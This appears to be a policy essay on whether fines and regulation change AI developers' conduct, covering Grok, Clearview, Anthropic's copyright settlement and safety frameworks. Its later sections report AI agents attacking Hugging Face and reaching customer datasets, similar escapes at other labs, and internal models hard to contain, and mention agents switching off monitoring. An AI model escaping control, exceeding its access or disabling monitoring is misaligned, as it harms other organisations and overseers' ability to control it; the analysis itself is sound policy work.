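Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. By 12 January X had restricted access to Grok's image function, which only added to governments' anger, according to Michigan Public (2026). That day Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation. It said it could fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in the most serious cases, ask a court to have the site blocked in Britain. Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok, and California announced its own investigation on 14 January. Late that day, X said that Grok would no longer edit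 images of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

The change was less complete than X's announcement suggested. Associated Press' *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (2026) describes a test the next morning in which free users could still edit images through a button on X and through Grok's website and app. X took nine days to announce a restriction and longer to apply it everywhere.

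The blocks in Malaysia and Indonesia had an immediate effect, while any fine was months or years away. Ofcom was still publishing updates on its investigation in October, and in December Vergnolle was still describing the Commission's investigation as a critical test of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. But X could not have known in January how slow the regulators would be. The possibility of losing 10% of its revenue may well have influenced it, though public disgust and the loss of whole countries might have been enough on their own.

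The EU has since banned AI tools that digitally undress people, effective in the first week of December. The ban should be easier to enforce than the rules X was accused of breaking, because a regulator has to show only that a company offered such a tool, not that it managed its risks badly.

### When the fine came first

The closest example of a fine followed by a change also involves X. The Commission fined it €120 million in December 2025, partly because its blue checkmarks could mislead users about whom to trust. On 15 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct its violations, according to Lecourrier.vn's *L’UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l’amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

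The fine was not the only pressure on X, because the Commission had also ordered it to propose remedies and could have imposed further penalties if it refused. X is still fighting the fine in court. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X's case. The checkmarks are also a social network feature that has little to do with AI.

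Clearview AI is the clearest case of a company continuing a practice after being fined for it. The American company collects photos of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool for searching them. In 2022, the Italian and French regulators each fined it €20 million, and the French regulator also ordered it to stop collecting photos of people in France without a legal basis. In 2023, the French regulator fined it another €5.2 million because it had not shown that it had obeyed the order.

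Clearview had no office in the EU, so regulators had little hope of collecting the money. British regulators have the same difficulty. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, Ofcom's head of online safety explains that fines are particularly hard to recover from overseas sites with no British assets (Griffiths, 2026). Griffiths suggests that courts should be able to block a service that doesn't pay a fine, or cut off its British income. Most leading frontier developers have offices and large customers in Europe, so they could not ignore a fine as easily. A foreign company that lets anyone download its models for free might be able to ignore one.

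Developers have also changed a product before any regulator fined them. In October 2026 OpenAI began adding an invisible watermark to text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, after Anthropic took a similar step. Adnkronos' *OpenAI introduce la filigrana invisibile nei testi di ChatGPT e Codex* (2026) attributes OpenAI's decision to the AI Act's transparency duties, which carry fines of up to 3% of turnover. If that is right, the watermark is some of the best evidence so far that an AI law backed by fines can change what developers release. But a watermark costs little and does not delay a launch, so this case is weak evidence that fines would get developers to adopt more expensive safeguards.

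### A $1.5 billion payment

Anthropic's largest known legal payment went to authors and publishers, because the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that training models on books was fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work copied wilfully, so the roughly 480,000 works in the case could have cost Anthropic more than $70 billion.

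Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work, to settle a copyright lawsuit. The court gave final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The payment compensates for past copying and is not a fine for an unsafe model, but it shows how a developer responds to a very large bill.

By Fortune's figures, the settlement was larger than Anthropic's revenue for the quarter in which it settled, yet it had little effect on what the company sold. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to withdraw any model and could keep training on books it had bought. In early 2024, months before the authors sued, it had hired a former Google Books manager to obtain books, and it then bought and scanned printed copies in bulk. The judge found that by then the company had become less keen on pirated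 books "for legal reasons". The payment came too late to cause that switch, but fear of a lawsuit probably contributed to it.

By a rough calculation, buying seven million books at $20 each would have cost Anthropic $140 million. That would have been cheaper in expectation than pirating them if Anthropic had put its chance of having to pay $1.5 billion at more than about 9%. Anthropic also lost little by switching, because bought books are as useful for training as pirated ones. A developer that has not finished a safeguard has no such substitute and can comply only by delaying deployment.

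### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it became law. On 21 August 2026, about a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the act (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). Nobody had fined the company by then. Other states' attorneys general wrote to it that month, but California did not announce its formal investigation until September.

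OpenAI wants the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor them for signs of serious incidents. OpenAI would define a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition seems to fit the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents reached customer datasets. It would probably not cover an agent that switched off monitoring or damaged systems inside OpenAI, even though such an agent might be just as hard to control.

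Constantin reports that OpenAI is also rewriting its safety rules because of the incident. The new rules could affect its deployment decisions directly, and sooner than a change in the law would.

OpenAI may have changed its mind about SB 53 because the attack alarmed it, but it also had commercial reasons. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, so a new duty would also bind rivals with the same problem. California's legislators were likely to revisit the law anyway, and OpenAI could hope to keep the definition narrow by proposing its own wording. Supporting an amendment also imposes no new obligations until it passes. OpenAI changed its position without being penalized, and the existing fines can hardly explain the change, because the incident fell outside SB 53's reporting rules.

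### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety frameworks take competitors' actions into account. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

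Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar clause in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own model would then add little to the risk. In that case, it would publicly acknowledge the danger and urge the US government to regulate. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

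The argument behind these clauses is strongest for misuse. If criminals can already get help with a weapon from one company's model, a second model with the same ability adds less danger, and withholding it may just send customers to the less careful company. The argument is much weaker for loss of control. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping and causing a disaster, releasing the second nearly doubles the risk.

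Rival-release clauses also limit how much the state fines can deter. Suppose one developer breaks its framework by releasing a model without adequate safeguards, and pays $1 million. Four others could then use their own clauses to weaken their safeguards without owing a fine, because each would be following its framework. The Commission could still ask whether each of the four had met the European duty to reduce systemic risk.

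*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks of 12 companies and found that several measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. Most also use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it is often unclear who can veto a release. The paper scored the frameworks on 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. These scores measure written commitments, so a company with a vague framework may still be careful in practice.

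### Models that staff think are unsafe to release

Developers may hold a model back even when they have little to fear from fines. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

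OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. In these replies, neither company firmly committed to any delay.

California had sued OpenAI eight days before the Axios report, so legal pressure may have contributed to its caution. But a company has other good reasons not to sell a model it cannot control. The model could attack customers, damage the company's own systems or lead to much stricter laws. These losses are part of L in the earlier inequality, and they could outweigh the gain from release even if the fine were zero.

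Competition still gives both companies a reason to keep using such a model internally, because it can help build its successor. According to Axios, staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A heavy fine on release alone would make internal-only use more attractive and would not address the danger that Anthropic's reply acknowledges. The state laws cover internal use mainly through developers' frameworks and, in California and New York, through confidential risk summaries for the state. A company that never releases its most dangerous model might therefore tell the public less about it than about a safer one it sells.
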